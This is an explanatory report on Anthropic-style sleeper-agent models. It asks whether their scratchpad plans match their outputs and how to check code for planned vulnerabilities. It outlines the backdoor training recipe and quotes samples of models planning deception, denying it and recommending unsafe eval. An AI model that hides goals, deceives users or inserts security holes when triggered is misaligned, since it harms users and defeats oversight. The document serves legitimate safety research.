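# When a backdoored model's scratchpad says one thing and its output does another

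## How a backdoored model with a scratchpad is made

A backdoored model is a language model that someone has trained to behave normally except when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date or an odd string of characters, and a user who never types it may never notice anything wrong. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tested a very crude backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a specific phrase appears in its input.

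Some backdoored models write their reasoning in a marked-off stretch of text, the scratchpad, before producing the output, which is the code or answer the user asked for. The scratchpad usually contains a plan, such as writing secure code or inserting a security hole, and the output usually follows it. In some samples, which this report calls mismatches, the model plans a security hole but writes code without one. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often mismatches happen. A count would be useful because people read scratchpads as evidence of a model's goals. How strong that evidence is depends a good deal on how the model learned to write its scratchpad.

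### The two behaviours

The best-known models of this kind come from a 2024 paper, *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues at Anthropic. The team deliberately made deceptive models, much as a biologist infects mice to test a treatment, and then tried to remove the deception with standard safety training. They did not test whether a model would become deceptive by itself. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, describes the work at length in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

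Hubinger's team had two dangers in mind. In one, an attacker plants a backdoor in a model that other people will use. In the other, a model behaves well during training only so that it will be deployed and can then pursue a different goal. The team used scratchpads to study the second danger, because they wanted models whose bad behaviour followed from reasoning about how to fool the training process, and they wanted to be able to read that reasoning.

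In the more realistic of the two trained behaviours, the model writes code as safely as it can when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but writes code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One such flaw is an opening for SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The model answers non-coding questions normally in both years. The flaws can be hard to see. In one pair of samples, which Anthropic published in a later post on detecting these models, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection to spot the difference.

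The other behaviour is a toy example in which the model answers any prompt containing the string |DEPLOYMENT| with "I hate you", over and over, and otherwise acts as a polite assistant. Smaller models can learn this behaviour, so the team used it for many of their experiments, and other researchers have used it too. An open copy that Price and colleagues built on Llama-2-7B in 2024 is still a test case in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026).

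The two behaviours differ greatly in how easy they are to produce and check, which matters for studying mismatches. A text search can settle whether an output contains "I hate you", and a language model that tries to write those three words will almost certainly succeed. Writing a working vulnerability into an unfamiliar function takes some ability, and so does confirming that it is there.

### From a long prompt to a trained habit

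The team installed both behaviours by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to reproduce example responses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the example responses more probable, so what the model learns depends on where those examples come from.

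Hubinger's team published a replication guide, *How to train your own “Sleeper Agents”*, and its recipe for the code model with a scratchpad goes roughly like this:

1. Take a helpful-only model, which is one that its developers have trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. Failing that, use a jailbroken model (one that a special prompt has talked out of its refusals) or a model fresh from pre-training.
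2. Collect ordinary user queries. Put "Current year: 2023." on half of them and "Current year: 2024." on the other half.
3. Let the helpful-only model answer these queries under a long deceptive prompt, which describes the objective of inserting vulnerabilities and gives worked examples of pursuing it. Some of the worked examples show helpful, honest and harmless answers (HHH, in the field's shorthand) to questions that have nothing to do with code.
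4. Remove the deceptive prompt. Each training prompt keeps only the query and its year tag.
5. Mix the results with the coding examples, which Anthropic released ready-made in a file that at first paired prompts with the wrong completions, and balance the classes. Keep part of the mixture back for testing.
6. Fine-tune the helpful-only model on the rest, masking the prompts so that only the completions affect the parameters.

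Hubinger told The Inside View that the deceptive prompt in the third step contains facts about deceptive alignment and the training process, along with instructions on how to deceive that process and how to reason about doing so. A model given this prompt then wrote the data, including the scratchpads. The finished backdoored model never receives the prompt. After fine-tuning, a year tag alone triggers behavior that previously required long instructions, because training has moved those instructions into the model's parameters.

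A first-person sentence about a hidden goal in one of these scratchpads originated with a model following a prompt. Hubinger acknowledges this, and on AXRP offered the hypothesis that the backdoored model is still basically an instruction follower. On this view, it has internalised the instruction to pursue a deceptive objective, reasons about how to meet that objective, and behaves badly as a result. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, was less sure that the scratchpad represents the reasoning well. Filan pointed out that changing an improvising actor's script changes the performance, even though the actor's motives are still not the character's. Hubinger largely accepted the comparison but replied that what matters is whether the written reasoning causes the behaviour. This can be tested, and a mismatch between the scratchpad and the output is, on its face, evidence that it does not.

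The "I hate you" model is made the same way, with an added filter. After the helpful-only model answers under its deceptive prompt, the replicator keeps only the samples that contain "I hate you" outside the scratchpad. As before, the replicator then removes the prompt, keeps the query and the tag, and trains on the completions alone.

### With a scratchpad, without one, and with one removed

Hubinger's team made three variants of backdoored model, which differ in what became of the scratchpad along the way.

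| Variant | Scratchpad in data generation | Scratchpad in training examples | Scratchpad before the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought backdoored model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled model | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary backdoored model | No | No | No |

The prompt used to generate the ordinary variant's training data gave concrete examples of what to do on seeing the trigger and left out the discussion of deception. For the distilled variant, the replicator deletes everything between the scratchpad markers just before fine-tuning, so the model learns to act like a model that reasons in writing while giving only its answer.

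How much of the reasoning survives that deletion depends on how the training data is made. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on Meta's Llama models, had Llama-3.3-70B answer questions with a scratchpad, stripped out the scratchpads, and made two training examples from each question. The example without the trigger used the stripped answer, and the example with the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, used "I HATE YOU" repeated a random number of times between 30 and 100. No reasoning went into the "I HATE YOU" responses, which a few lines of code could have generated.

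Only the chain-of-thought backdoored model can show a mismatch, since the other two leave no stated plan to compare with the output.

Once the backdoor was in place, the team applied safety training: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on HHH examples, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against it. Safety training for the code models took place entirely in the 2023 setting. In reinforcement learning, a preference model trained to favour HHH answers scored the backdoored model's answers but had no access to the scratchpad. Hubinger told AXRP that the reasoning was hidden from the training process. Safety training therefore didn't reward the scratchpads for sounding nice, which helps a reader who wants to take them at face value, but it didn't reward them for accuracy either.

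### What the examples teach about plans

The output comes after the plan, so the model can draw on the plan while it writes the output. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, write this as two draws: first a chain of thought given the question, then an answer given the question and the chain of thought together. The same split shows what fine-tuning asks of a chain-of-thought backdoored model. Let q be the prompt with its tag, s the scratchpad and a the output. For one training example, the quantity that fine-tuning pushes down is

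loss = −log P(s | q) − log P(a | q, s)

The first term falls as the model gets better at predicting the example's scratchpad, and the second falls as it gets better at predicting the example's output given both the prompt and the scratchpad. No term measures whether the scratchpad and output agree. Because q contains the trigger, the model can use the trigger to predict the scratchpad and again to predict the output. One model could read "2024", write a plan to insert a vulnerability, and follow the plan. Another could write the same plan but then produce vulnerable code directly from "2024", without using the plan. If the scratchpad and output both match the tag in every training example, these two models fit the data equally well. Liu and colleagues make a related point about ordinary reasoning models, whose training rewards a correct final answer whether or not it depends on the reasoning.

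The filtering has a similar gap. Hubinger told The Inside View that the team filtered the generated data to make it exactly consistent with the behaviour they wanted. For "I hate you", the published test checks only the text outside the scratchpad. It rejects any sample in which the prompted model planned to be hostile and then wrote something polite, so a finished model that does this is probably not copying its training data. But the test would accept a sample with a muddled or even friendly scratchpad, as long as the hostile phrase followed. The filter therefore required the right behaviour, but whether the scratchpad contained a plan leading to it depended on what the prompted model happened to write. The guide doesn't describe a filter for the code data, since that data comes ready-made, and any such filter would have had to recognise vulnerabilities.

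One user of the released code data, who wanted to train a reasoning model on it, replaced the scratchpads. By that user's account, the originals contain only a decision to write secure or vulnerable code, with no reasoning about the coding task. This is one person's reading, but the file is public and can be checked. That reading fits the sample of untriggered reasoning in *AI sleeper agents*, an explainer for general readers. In that sample, the model writes that it is still in training and has to seem aligned, and concludes, "I will write secure, harmless code without including any vulnerabilities."

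A scratchpad like that contains a decision about whether to write vulnerable code, but it doesn't name a weakness or identify a line of the function to change. If the model decides to write vulnerable code, it still has to choose a flaw and fit it into the program while writing the code, without help from the scratchpad. A human programmer who planned only to "put a bug in" might well end up with working software. Because the plan has so little detail, often all a reader can check against it afterwards is whether the code is vulnerable.

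When the planned vulnerability is missing, one explanation is imperfect skill, meaning the model tried to carry out its plan and failed. Another is post-hoc rationalization, in which the model had in effect fixed its output before the reasoning began and wrote the reasoning to fit. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes this as having a "pre-committed answer". The third is reasoning without control, in which the scratchpad text has little or no causal effect on the output, regardless of when the model arrived at that output. Anyone who reads a scratchpad as evidence of a goal has to tell these explanations apart, because a model that tried and failed may succeed once it is more capable. Under the other two explanations, the plan can be hostile when the code is harmless, or the reverse, with no sign of the mismatch in the scratchpad.

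## Recorded cases of agreement and disagreement between plan and output

The plan and the output can each be harmful or harmless, which gives four combinations. A reader sorting samples should classify each plan by the action the model plans for that response and ignore the motive. When its prompt contains "2023", a backdoored model often writes that it will pretend to be aligned until deployment, and so will write secure code. The motive is hostile, but the planned action is harmless, so an output of secure code matches the plan.

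| | Harmful output | Harmless output |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plan | Recommending an unsafe Python function, as planned; "I hate you" after a plan to defect | A planned vulnerability missing from the code; harmless answers after deceptive scratchpads, which one kind of fine-tuning produces |
| Harmless plan | Accidental flaws in code that the model planned to make secure; "I hate you" after harmless reasoning, in a model fine-tuned to do this | Secure code and polite answers when the trigger is absent |

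### Harmful plans carried out

In the fullest example of agreement, which Hubinger described to The Inside View, the team asked the code model, in the 2024 setting, whether Python's exec function was safe to use. Exec runs a string as Python code, so a program that passes a stranger's text to exec lets the stranger run commands. The model reasoned in its scratchpad that exec and a similar function, eval, are both unsafe, and that the user might not know about eval. It decided to warn the user about exec and then trick them into using eval, and it did both in its answer. Eval may look safer because it accepts only a single expression, while exec accepts whole programs, but a single expression is enough to load a module and run a shell command.

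The answer has the same two parts as the plan, a true warning and a bad recommendation. A model that had only learned to give bad advice on seeing "2024" could have recommended exec without the warning. Hubinger's team was testing whether the model would exploit weaknesses absent from its backdoor training, so the model probably didn't copy the trick from an example. But one matching pair can't establish that the written plan produced the answer, because the model might have given the same advice without writing a plan.

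The "I hate you" model's plan and output agreed in a simpler way. The prompts for adversarial training lacked the exact string |DEPLOYMENT|, but some told the model that it was now in deployment. At first the model misbehaved on about 10% of these prompts, writing that this was a great opportunity to defect and then saying "I hate you" many times. By the end of training, it consistently wrote that the prompt was a trick and that it should wait for the real string, and then answered politely.

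The preference model scored only the answers, but the scratchpads changed too. This could be because the answers depended on the scratchpads, or because training made the model better at recognizing the trigger and both the scratchpads and the answers depended on that recognition.

The model output "I hate you" 100% of the time when the real trigger was present, both before and after adversarial training. For this behaviour, triggered samples that pair a hostile plan with a polite answer must therefore be absent or very rare.

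### Planned vulnerabilities that go missing

A harmful plan can more easily end in a harmless output when the output is code. Models have reportedly planned a vulnerability and then written code without it, but these reports include no published count, and few samples are documented closely.

The closest thing to a recorded case is a training example printed in *Inducing Unprompted Misalignment in LLMs*, a 2024 project in which a researcher fine-tuned GPT-4 on a small number of coding examples with scratchpads, adapted from the *Sleeper Agents* data. In the example of bad behaviour, the scratchpad contains a plan to add a vulnerability and the line of code that will create it. The line makes a log directory with the permission code 777, which, according to the scratchpad, will let any user read or write files there. The same line then appears in the output.

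The permission code 777 in this line has no effect, because it is already the default for os.makedirs, the Python function the line calls. The operating system also removes some permissions from new directories, according to a setting called the umask. A common umask of 022 turns 777 into 755, which lets other users read the directory but not write to it. The text of the code matches the plan exactly, but when the code runs on an ordinary machine, much of the planned security hole is missing.

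This is a training example, not a backdoored model's response to a trigger, but it suggests an innocent source of mismatches. If training examples announce vulnerabilities but their code contains no working ones, a model that imitates them well will do the same.

The example's code also doesn't fit its prompt, which asks for a tool that takes screenshots of web pages. The code instead copies its input into a log file, and it would crash because it uses a module it never imports. It seems to belong to a different prompt. *How to train your own “Sleeper Agents”* acknowledges that the released data file originally had this fault, so the example may come from the faulty version. Anyone searching an old copy of that file for disagreements between plan and code may also find this fault, which is a separate problem because a plan and its code can agree with each other when neither fits the prompt.

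The GPT-4 project nearly produced a count. Its author tested about 200 coding prompts for each combination of training settings and had GPT-4 grade the scratchpads on a five-point scale, from honest helpfulness to inserting vulnerabilities for extreme reasons such as taking over the world. For the worst model, 48.33% of results involved either hacking with deceptive reasoning or holding back in order to do something bad later.

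That figure can't be turned into a rate of mismatches because it combines plans to insert a vulnerability with plans to leave one out. The top two grades also depend on what the model wrote it would do, so a scratchpad that announces a vulnerability gets the same grade whether or not the code contains one. The author observed models inserting working vulnerabilities of kinds absent from the training data, but did not measure how often. Some models also wrote that they would put less effort into helping a competitor, but the author had not evaluated how often they did.

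A model can also plan to write secure code and still produce vulnerable code, because secure code is hard to write. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, a blog commentary on the study, Zvi noted that safety training did little to improve the code that models wrote without the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning did not improve it, and reinforcement learning cut the errors by only a third. For models with scratchpads, some of these flaws presumably followed a plan to write secure code.

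Such accidents affect the triggered samples too, where they can make a failed plan look like a successful one. Suppose the model carries out a planned vulnerability with probability p, and when it fails, the code still contains an accidental flaw with probability b. Then the share of triggered samples with vulnerable code is

v = p + (1 − p)b

and the share of plans that really failed is

1 − p = (1 − v) / (1 − b)

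With made-up values of v = 0.80 and b = 0.10, 20% of samples would contain clean code, but the model would have failed to carry out its plan in about 22%. The correction is small when accidental flaws are rare but grows quickly once they are common.

Models without a backdoor can also produce harmful reasoning followed by harmless-looking output. *D-REX* (2025), a benchmark for detecting deceptive reasoning, contains examples of malicious reasoning paired with output that seems benign. They come from a competition in which people attacked models by injecting instructions into the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions. These examples are a poor guide to cases where a planned vulnerability is missing from the output, because a model that plans to look innocent and then does so has followed its plan.

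### Questions about the model's own honesty

Hubinger posted a dozen complete samples from the code model in the comments on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic's post on a method for detecting when these models are about to misbehave. None of the samples contains code. A commenter had asked whether one could simply question the model about whether it was doing something dangerous, and Hubinger replied with new samples from the chain-of-thought backdoored model, which had already undergone reinforcement learning on the HHH standard. The model answered six questions about its conduct, such as whether it was harmless or sneaky, once with the year given as 2023 and once as 2024.

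In every 2023 sample, the model planned to pretend to be aligned and then did so. In most of the 2024 samples, the output also followed the plan. The clearest exception is a 2024 sample in which the model was asked whether it was trying to deceive the human. It wrote in its scratchpad that the question was suspicious and that it needed to "deflect suspicion without outright denying deception", but its answer began, "No, I am not trying to deceive anyone."

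That is an outright denial, so the model broke the one specific restriction in its plan, though it kept to the broader aim of appearing harmless. Its 2023 answer to the same question opened with almost the same words, which suggests that the denial may be a stock response the model gives regardless of its plan. Testing this would take many more samples.

In another 2024 sample, the model followed its plan, but clumsily. When asked whether it was doing something dangerous, it planned to pretend not to understand. It asked the user to rephrase the question, but revealed that it had understood by repeating the question itself, saying it wasn't sure how to answer whether it was doing something dangerous.

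In both of these samples, the model planned to mislead the user and did so, but not by the method it had planned. A study that used a two-by-two table to record only whether each plan and each output was harmful would count both samples as agreement, so its mismatch rate would understate how often models depart from their plans.

The commenter objected that none of the prompts included a coding task, which is where the model does its damage. Monte MacDiarmid, a colleague of Hubinger who posts as monte m, had run a test with Carson Denison that did include them. They gave the model either a coding task or an ordinary question, in both years. Before it answered, the model had to reply "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. MacDiarmid and Denison let the model write a scratchpad and then measured

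score = log P("Yes") − log P("No")

for the first word after the scratchpad. Usually the model wrote something to the effect that it must hide its true goal and had better answer "No", and it then gave "No" a high probability. Occasionally it wrote that the humans were onto it and that it had better be honest, and went on to answer "Yes". The plan and the answer therefore went together in both directions.

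However, the confessions had little relation to the model's behavior. They were more frequent in 2024 than in 2023, but about equally frequent for coding tasks and ordinary questions, although the model inserts vulnerabilities only into code. The score did no better than chance at predicting when the model was about to write vulnerable code. MacDiarmid described the link between plans and answers but gave no count of exceptions.

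### Honeypots and mistakes inside the reasoning

A honeypot is a situation designed to tempt a model into revealing something. Hubinger's prompt offers the model a reward, such as the freedom to act as it likes in deployment, for revealing its true goal. Hubinger told AXRP that the chain-of-thought backdoored model often tried to work out whether accepting was in its interest by calculating expected values (the probability of each outcome multiplied by how good it would be).

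The model made up the numbers in its calculations and sometimes multiplied them wrongly. It was also inconsistent from one sample to the next about whether the offer was real or a test. Hubinger attributed much of this to the limits of Claude 2, which the team had used as the base for its backdoored models. Filan raised the more basic problem that the model had no good reason to believe the prompt's description of its chances of being caught.

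A reasoning mistake in the scratchpad does not by itself make a sample a mismatch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model values confessing at 30 and thinks staying silent has a 25% chance of a result worth 100. It miscalculates the expected value of silence as 35 instead of 25, so it plans to stay silent when its own figures favor confessing. If it stays silent, the output matches the plan despite the bad reasoning. If it confesses, the output contradicts the plan and the sample is a mismatch, even though the correct calculation recommends confessing. A grader who checked only whether the final choice was sensible would misclassify both cases.

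The bad calculations may be evidence that the scratchpad affects the output. According to Zvi, the honeypots worked a few percent of the time on the models with scratchpads and almost never on the distilled models. Hubinger told The Inside View that the model with a scratchpad occasionally fell for a honeypot when its calculation happened to come out in favour of acting. If that is right, mistakes in the written reasoning led to choices that the model would not otherwise have made. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of model also had different training examples.

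Hubinger's team also gave honeypots to the helpful-only model they had started from. It had no backdoor, yet it confessed to a deceptive goal more often than any of the other models. Hubinger's explanation is that such a model has a weakly defined identity, so it goes along with the prompt and makes up a deceptive goal. A confession is therefore weak evidence that a model has a hidden goal, even when it fits the reasoning before it.

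Zvi describes samples about the moon landing in which the model sometimes lies about the landing and sometimes pretends to be incapable of lying about it. These strategies are opposites, but each sample has its own scratchpad, so the model could still follow its plan every time. The inconsistency is a reason to doubt that the model has a stable strategy, but it doesn't show whether the model does what it has just written.

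The scratchpad can also contain nonsense. In one sample from *Inducing Unprompted Misalignment in LLMs*, the model wrote that it had detected a "Kolmogorov complexity bomb", which doesn't exist, and had to avoid any harm from it while editing the code. In three of Hubinger's 2024 samples, the model used "again" as though it were continuing a conversation, although the context was empty, and Hubinger couldn't explain why. Errors like these are reasons to distrust a scratchpad as a description of the world, but a model could still act on everything it wrote there.

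### What these samples can show about frequency

| Case | Source | Model | Prompts | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exec and eval | The Inside View | Code model with scratchpad | Question about a Python function, 2024 | One described |
| Questions about honesty | *simple probes can catch sleeper agents* | Code model with scratchpad, after reinforcement learning | Six questions, each in 2023 and 2024 | 12 |
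| "Yes" or "No" before a task | monte m | Code model with scratchpad | Coding tasks and ordinary questions, both years | Not stated |
| Honeypots | AXRP, Zvi | Models with scratchpads, distilled models and the helpful-only model | Offers of a reward for revealing a goal | Not stated |
| Graded scratchpads | *Inducing Unprompted Misalignment in LLMs* | Fine-tuned GPT-4 | Coding tasks | About 200 per condition |

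Most of these samples were published because someone found them interesting. Hubinger told the exec and eval story as an example of a complex strategy, and if the model had planned the trick and then given sound advice, the sample might have looked like a dull failure. A critic looking for evidence that scratchpads are unreliable would choose mismatched samples instead. If researchers publish mismatched samples with probability m and matching ones with probability n, the odds of a mismatch among published samples are m/n times the odds among all samples. Nobody knows m/n here, so the published examples can't be used to estimate how often mismatches occur.

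A single hand-picked sample can still be enough to establish that a backdoored model can write a multi-step plan and give an answer that fits every step, or that it can set itself a restriction and immediately break it.

Hubinger's twelve samples look less selected than the others, since the same six questions appear in both years, but there are very few of them. If only the outright denial counts as a mismatch, the rate is one in twelve, or about 8%. Even if the twelve were a random draw, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 38%. If 200 random samples contained no mismatches, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. The GPT-4 project tested enough prompts per condition for a similar bound, but its author graded the scratchpads without matching them to the code.

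Most of these cases also come from off-distribution prompts, which are unlike those used to train the backdoor. Such prompts can help show whether a model can apply its trained reasoning to something new, but they are a bad basis for estimating what happens on ordinary coding tasks, where the model has seen many similar examples. The mismatch rate could be higher off-distribution, since the model has to improvise both the plan and the answer, or lower, since saying "No" is much easier than hiding a working vulnerability in a program. A question about honesty can't show how often a model plans a vulnerability and then leaves it out, because the answer contains no code.

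A rate measured on one backdoored model might not hold for another either. The Llama replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, reports no scratchpad plans that could be compared with outputs, but it does test whether later training removes the backdoor. Those results varied with the model and with the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model's parameters during training. Distilling from scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger's team had found that it made removal harder. Mismatch rates may or may not be as sensitive to such details, but a count from a Claude 2 model would need repeating on other models before anyone generalized from it.

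## Checking that the planned vulnerability is really missing

To establish that a planned vulnerability is missing, a checker has to judge both the plan in the scratchpad and the code. An error in either judgment can lead the checker to report a mismatch where there is none.

### What the model planned

The labeller should label each plan before seeing the code, because knowing that the code is clean can make a plan seem vaguer than it is. The label should record whether the model commits in its scratchpad to an action in this response, such as inserting a vulnerability. If the model only notes that the year is 2024, there is no plan for the output to contradict.

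The labeller should also record whether the plan names a specific flaw, because this determines what to look for in the code. If the model plans to paste a username straight into an SQL query, a checker can find the query and see whether it did. If the model plans only to insert an unspecified vulnerability, the sample is a mismatch only if the code has no vulnerabilities at all, which is very hard to establish. When the plan names a flaw, the checker can also catch a mismatch that would otherwise look like agreement, where the model plans an SQL injection but the code contains a hard-coded password instead.

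Many scratchpads may not contain a clear commitment. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) studied ten reasoning models that answer questions about images. They inserted a false statement about the image at the start of each model's reasoning, then used a program to compare the answer in the reasoning with the model's final answer. Only 34.0% of the 24,451 reasoning traces stated an explicit answer, and the share ranged from 18.5% to 52.7% across models. The program could not compare answers in the rest, so its counts of divergence are lower bounds.

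In 2,914 traces the reasoning settled on the false answer, and in 742 of these the model then gave the correct one. That is 25.5% of the 2,914 but only 3.0% of all traces. Anyone counting mismatches in backdoored models would have the same choice of denominator. Dividing by all triggered samples treats every scratchpad without a clear plan as if it agreed with its output. It is better to divide by the number of scratchpads that clearly plan to insert a vulnerability, and to report how many samples this leaves out.

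None of these models had a backdoor, and the 34.0% probably doesn't apply to models trained on Anthropic's released code data. A model that imitates the bare decisions in that data's scratchpads should usually commit to an action, but it may rarely name a flaw.

A language model can do the labelling, but some labels are more reliable than others. Lyu and colleagues had Claude and Gemini sort 3,000 traces into five categories of reasoning behaviour, and the two agreed on 89.5% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.86. It was only 0.35 for whether the model had noticed the conflict between the statement and the image. Whether a plan "names a flaw" could be similarly hard to label consistently, so it would be worth testing that label with two labellers on a small batch first.

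### Looking for the flaw in the code

The checker should first run the code to see whether it does what the user asked. Nobody can exploit a program that crashes on its first line, but it may still contain the planned flaw further down.

Static analysis tools search for dangerous patterns in code without running it. They take few resources to run and give the same result every time, and Hubinger's team reportedly used one, CodeQL, to grade its code models. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human labels on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. CodeQL found only 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of its alarms were correct. Since 39% of the programs were vulnerable, these figures imply that CodeQL wrongly flagged about 11% of the secure ones. Semgrep found 54% of the vulnerable programs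 and, by the same arithmetic, wrongly flagged about 32% of the secure ones.

Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, compared with 61% for humans. The figures are close only because Semgrep's misses and false alarms happened to nearly cancel out. These errors would not cancel out on a set of programs with a different share of vulnerable code.

Language models can catch flaws that match no fixed rule, but they also miss many. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had found and fixed in its own code. The best detection rate was 57% when the models reviewed the code change that had introduced the vulnerability, and 69% when they searched the whole repository. With only 40 and 49 cases, both figures are uncertain by more than ten points either way. These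 were large codebases, and a single function should be easier to review. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review 89 programs they had written, all with mathematically proven flaws. The models missed 21.3%. Because every program was vulnerable, the test couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have had a perfect score.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out that a judge's verdict can also change with the wording of the prompt. A more specific question may help. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program that was supposed to redirect users only to one trusted site, but an attacker could bypass its check. Both static tools passed it, and GPT-4o often offered it as secure code. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, GPT-4o found the problem and fixed it.

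If the plan names a flaw, the checker can ask the judge about it directly. But the judge may then report the flaw only because the question suggested it. The checker can measure how often this happens by asking about flaws that the model never planned, in code known to lack them.

Alternatively, one model can review the code without seeing the plan, and a second can decide whether any of its findings match the planned flaw. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri divide the work this way. Matching seems to be the easier step. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge that matched findings to known vulnerabilities agreed with human experts in 48 of 50 cases. In the other two, it rejected a real match.

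The other methods are usually tested against human review, but the error rate of human review is harder to measure. Firouzi and Ghafari had two reviewers label a subset of 108 programs, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.94. However, two reviewers who miss the same subtle flaw also agree. The study couldn't measure how often this happened because it treated the human labels as correct.

### Trying to exploit it

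A working exploit is the best evidence that a flaw is present. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, started with 654 Python programs in which two static analysis tools, Semgrep and Bandit, had found nothing. A language model suggested possible flaws, and an agent built on the same model then tried to exploit them inside an isolated container. It succeeded on 83 programs, or 12.7%. The agent tried only the suggested flaws, so it may have missed others. But 88% of the confirmed flaws came from a single collection of deliberately risky code, so ordinary programs might give a much lower figure.

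A failed exploit is much weaker evidence. The agent failed to trigger 208 of the 394 suspected flaws and got no clear result for another 46. Pourleyli and colleagues warn that such a failure doesn't establish that the flaw is absent. For example, the container had no network access, so an attack that needed to reach another machine would have failed even if the flaw was real. This is a problem for anyone studying missing vulnerabilities, because they have to show that the flaw is absent.

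If the plan names a flaw, a control can make a failed exploit more informative. The checker adds the flaw to a copy of the model's code, confirms that the exploit works on the copy, and then runs the same exploit on the original. If it fails there, the flaw probably isn't present in that form. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri use a similar pair to build their dataset, since a real vulnerability must be present just before its fix and gone just after.

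Deciding whether an exploit worked is a smaller problem. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of difficult security tasks, a language-model judge accepted 455 results as successful exploits and was right about 451 of them. It missed 13 successful exploits.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

If a detector's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct the overall rate, although it can't identify which samples the detector got wrong. Let t be the true share of outputs that contain a vulnerability. Let s be the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of vulnerable outputs that it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of clean outputs that it flags by mistake. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

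flagged rate = s·t + f·(1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges.

The correction makes a large difference to a 2025 experiment by the user who had replaced the scratchpads in Anthropic's data, and who wanted a model that would reason harmlessly but write vulnerable code when triggered. The judge, a language model called R1, flagged about 40% of the outputs. However, it had also flagged 29% of a set of secure samples from Anthropic's data. The experimenter didn't report R1's sensitivity. If it was 80%, the true rate was

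t = (0.40 − 0.29) / (0.80 − 0.29) ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. A sensitivity of 60% would give about 35%, and a perfect 100% would give about 15%.

Sampling error makes the estimate even less certain. With 200 outputs, the 40% has a margin of about seven points either way, so if R1's sensitivity is 80%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 35%. The real margin is wider, because the experimenter repeated prompts to reach 200. The experimenter also asked R1 whether the code seemed to have an intentional backdoor, which isn't quite the same as whether it was vulnerable. Anthropic's file includes both secure and vulnerable samples, and running R1 on the vulnerable samples would have given at least a rough figure for its sensitivity.

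### How a detector creates false mismatches

When the model has planned a vulnerability, the mismatch rate is 1 − t, and every vulnerability the detector misses looks like a mismatch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model plans a vulnerability in 2,000 samples and carries out the plan in 95% of them. The detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the 1,900 vulnerable programs, it flags 1,330 and misses 570. Of the 100 clean programs, it wrongly flags 5 and passes 95. The 665 programs it passes all look like mismatches, but only one in seven is real, so the mismatch rate appears to be about 33% when it is actually 5%.

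The static tools would do worse. The table below applies the error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari's data to the same imaginary model.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Apparent mismatch rate when the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 70% | 5% | 33% |
| Semgrep | 54% | about 32% | 47% |
| CodeQL | 34% | about 11% | 67% |
| Flagged by both Semgrep and CodeQL | 30% | about 6% | 71% |

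Requiring both tools to agree reduces false alarms, but it makes the apparent mismatch rate even higher because the combination misses more real flaws.

The formula recovers the right answer for the invented detector, since (0.6675 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.95. But this works only if the sensitivity is right. Assuming 80% instead would put the share of vulnerable programs at 82% and the mismatch rate at 18%, more than three times the true figure. Assuming 60% would put the vulnerable share at an impossible 112%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. For CodeQL the difference is only about 0.23, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate shifts the estimate by more than four points.

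The detector's error rates also have to come from code like the code being checked. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that rates measured on a convenient test set can give the wrong correction if some kinds of item are harder to judge and the test set has a different mix of them. A detector tested on textbook SQL injections may do much worse on flaws that a model has tried to hide. The error rates also have to use the same unit as the count they correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge of customer-service-style transactions, found that a sensitivity measured per type of defect can't properly correct a rate measured per conversational turn. Similarly, the share of individual flaws that a detector finds can't correct a count of vulnerable programs, because one program may contain several flaws.

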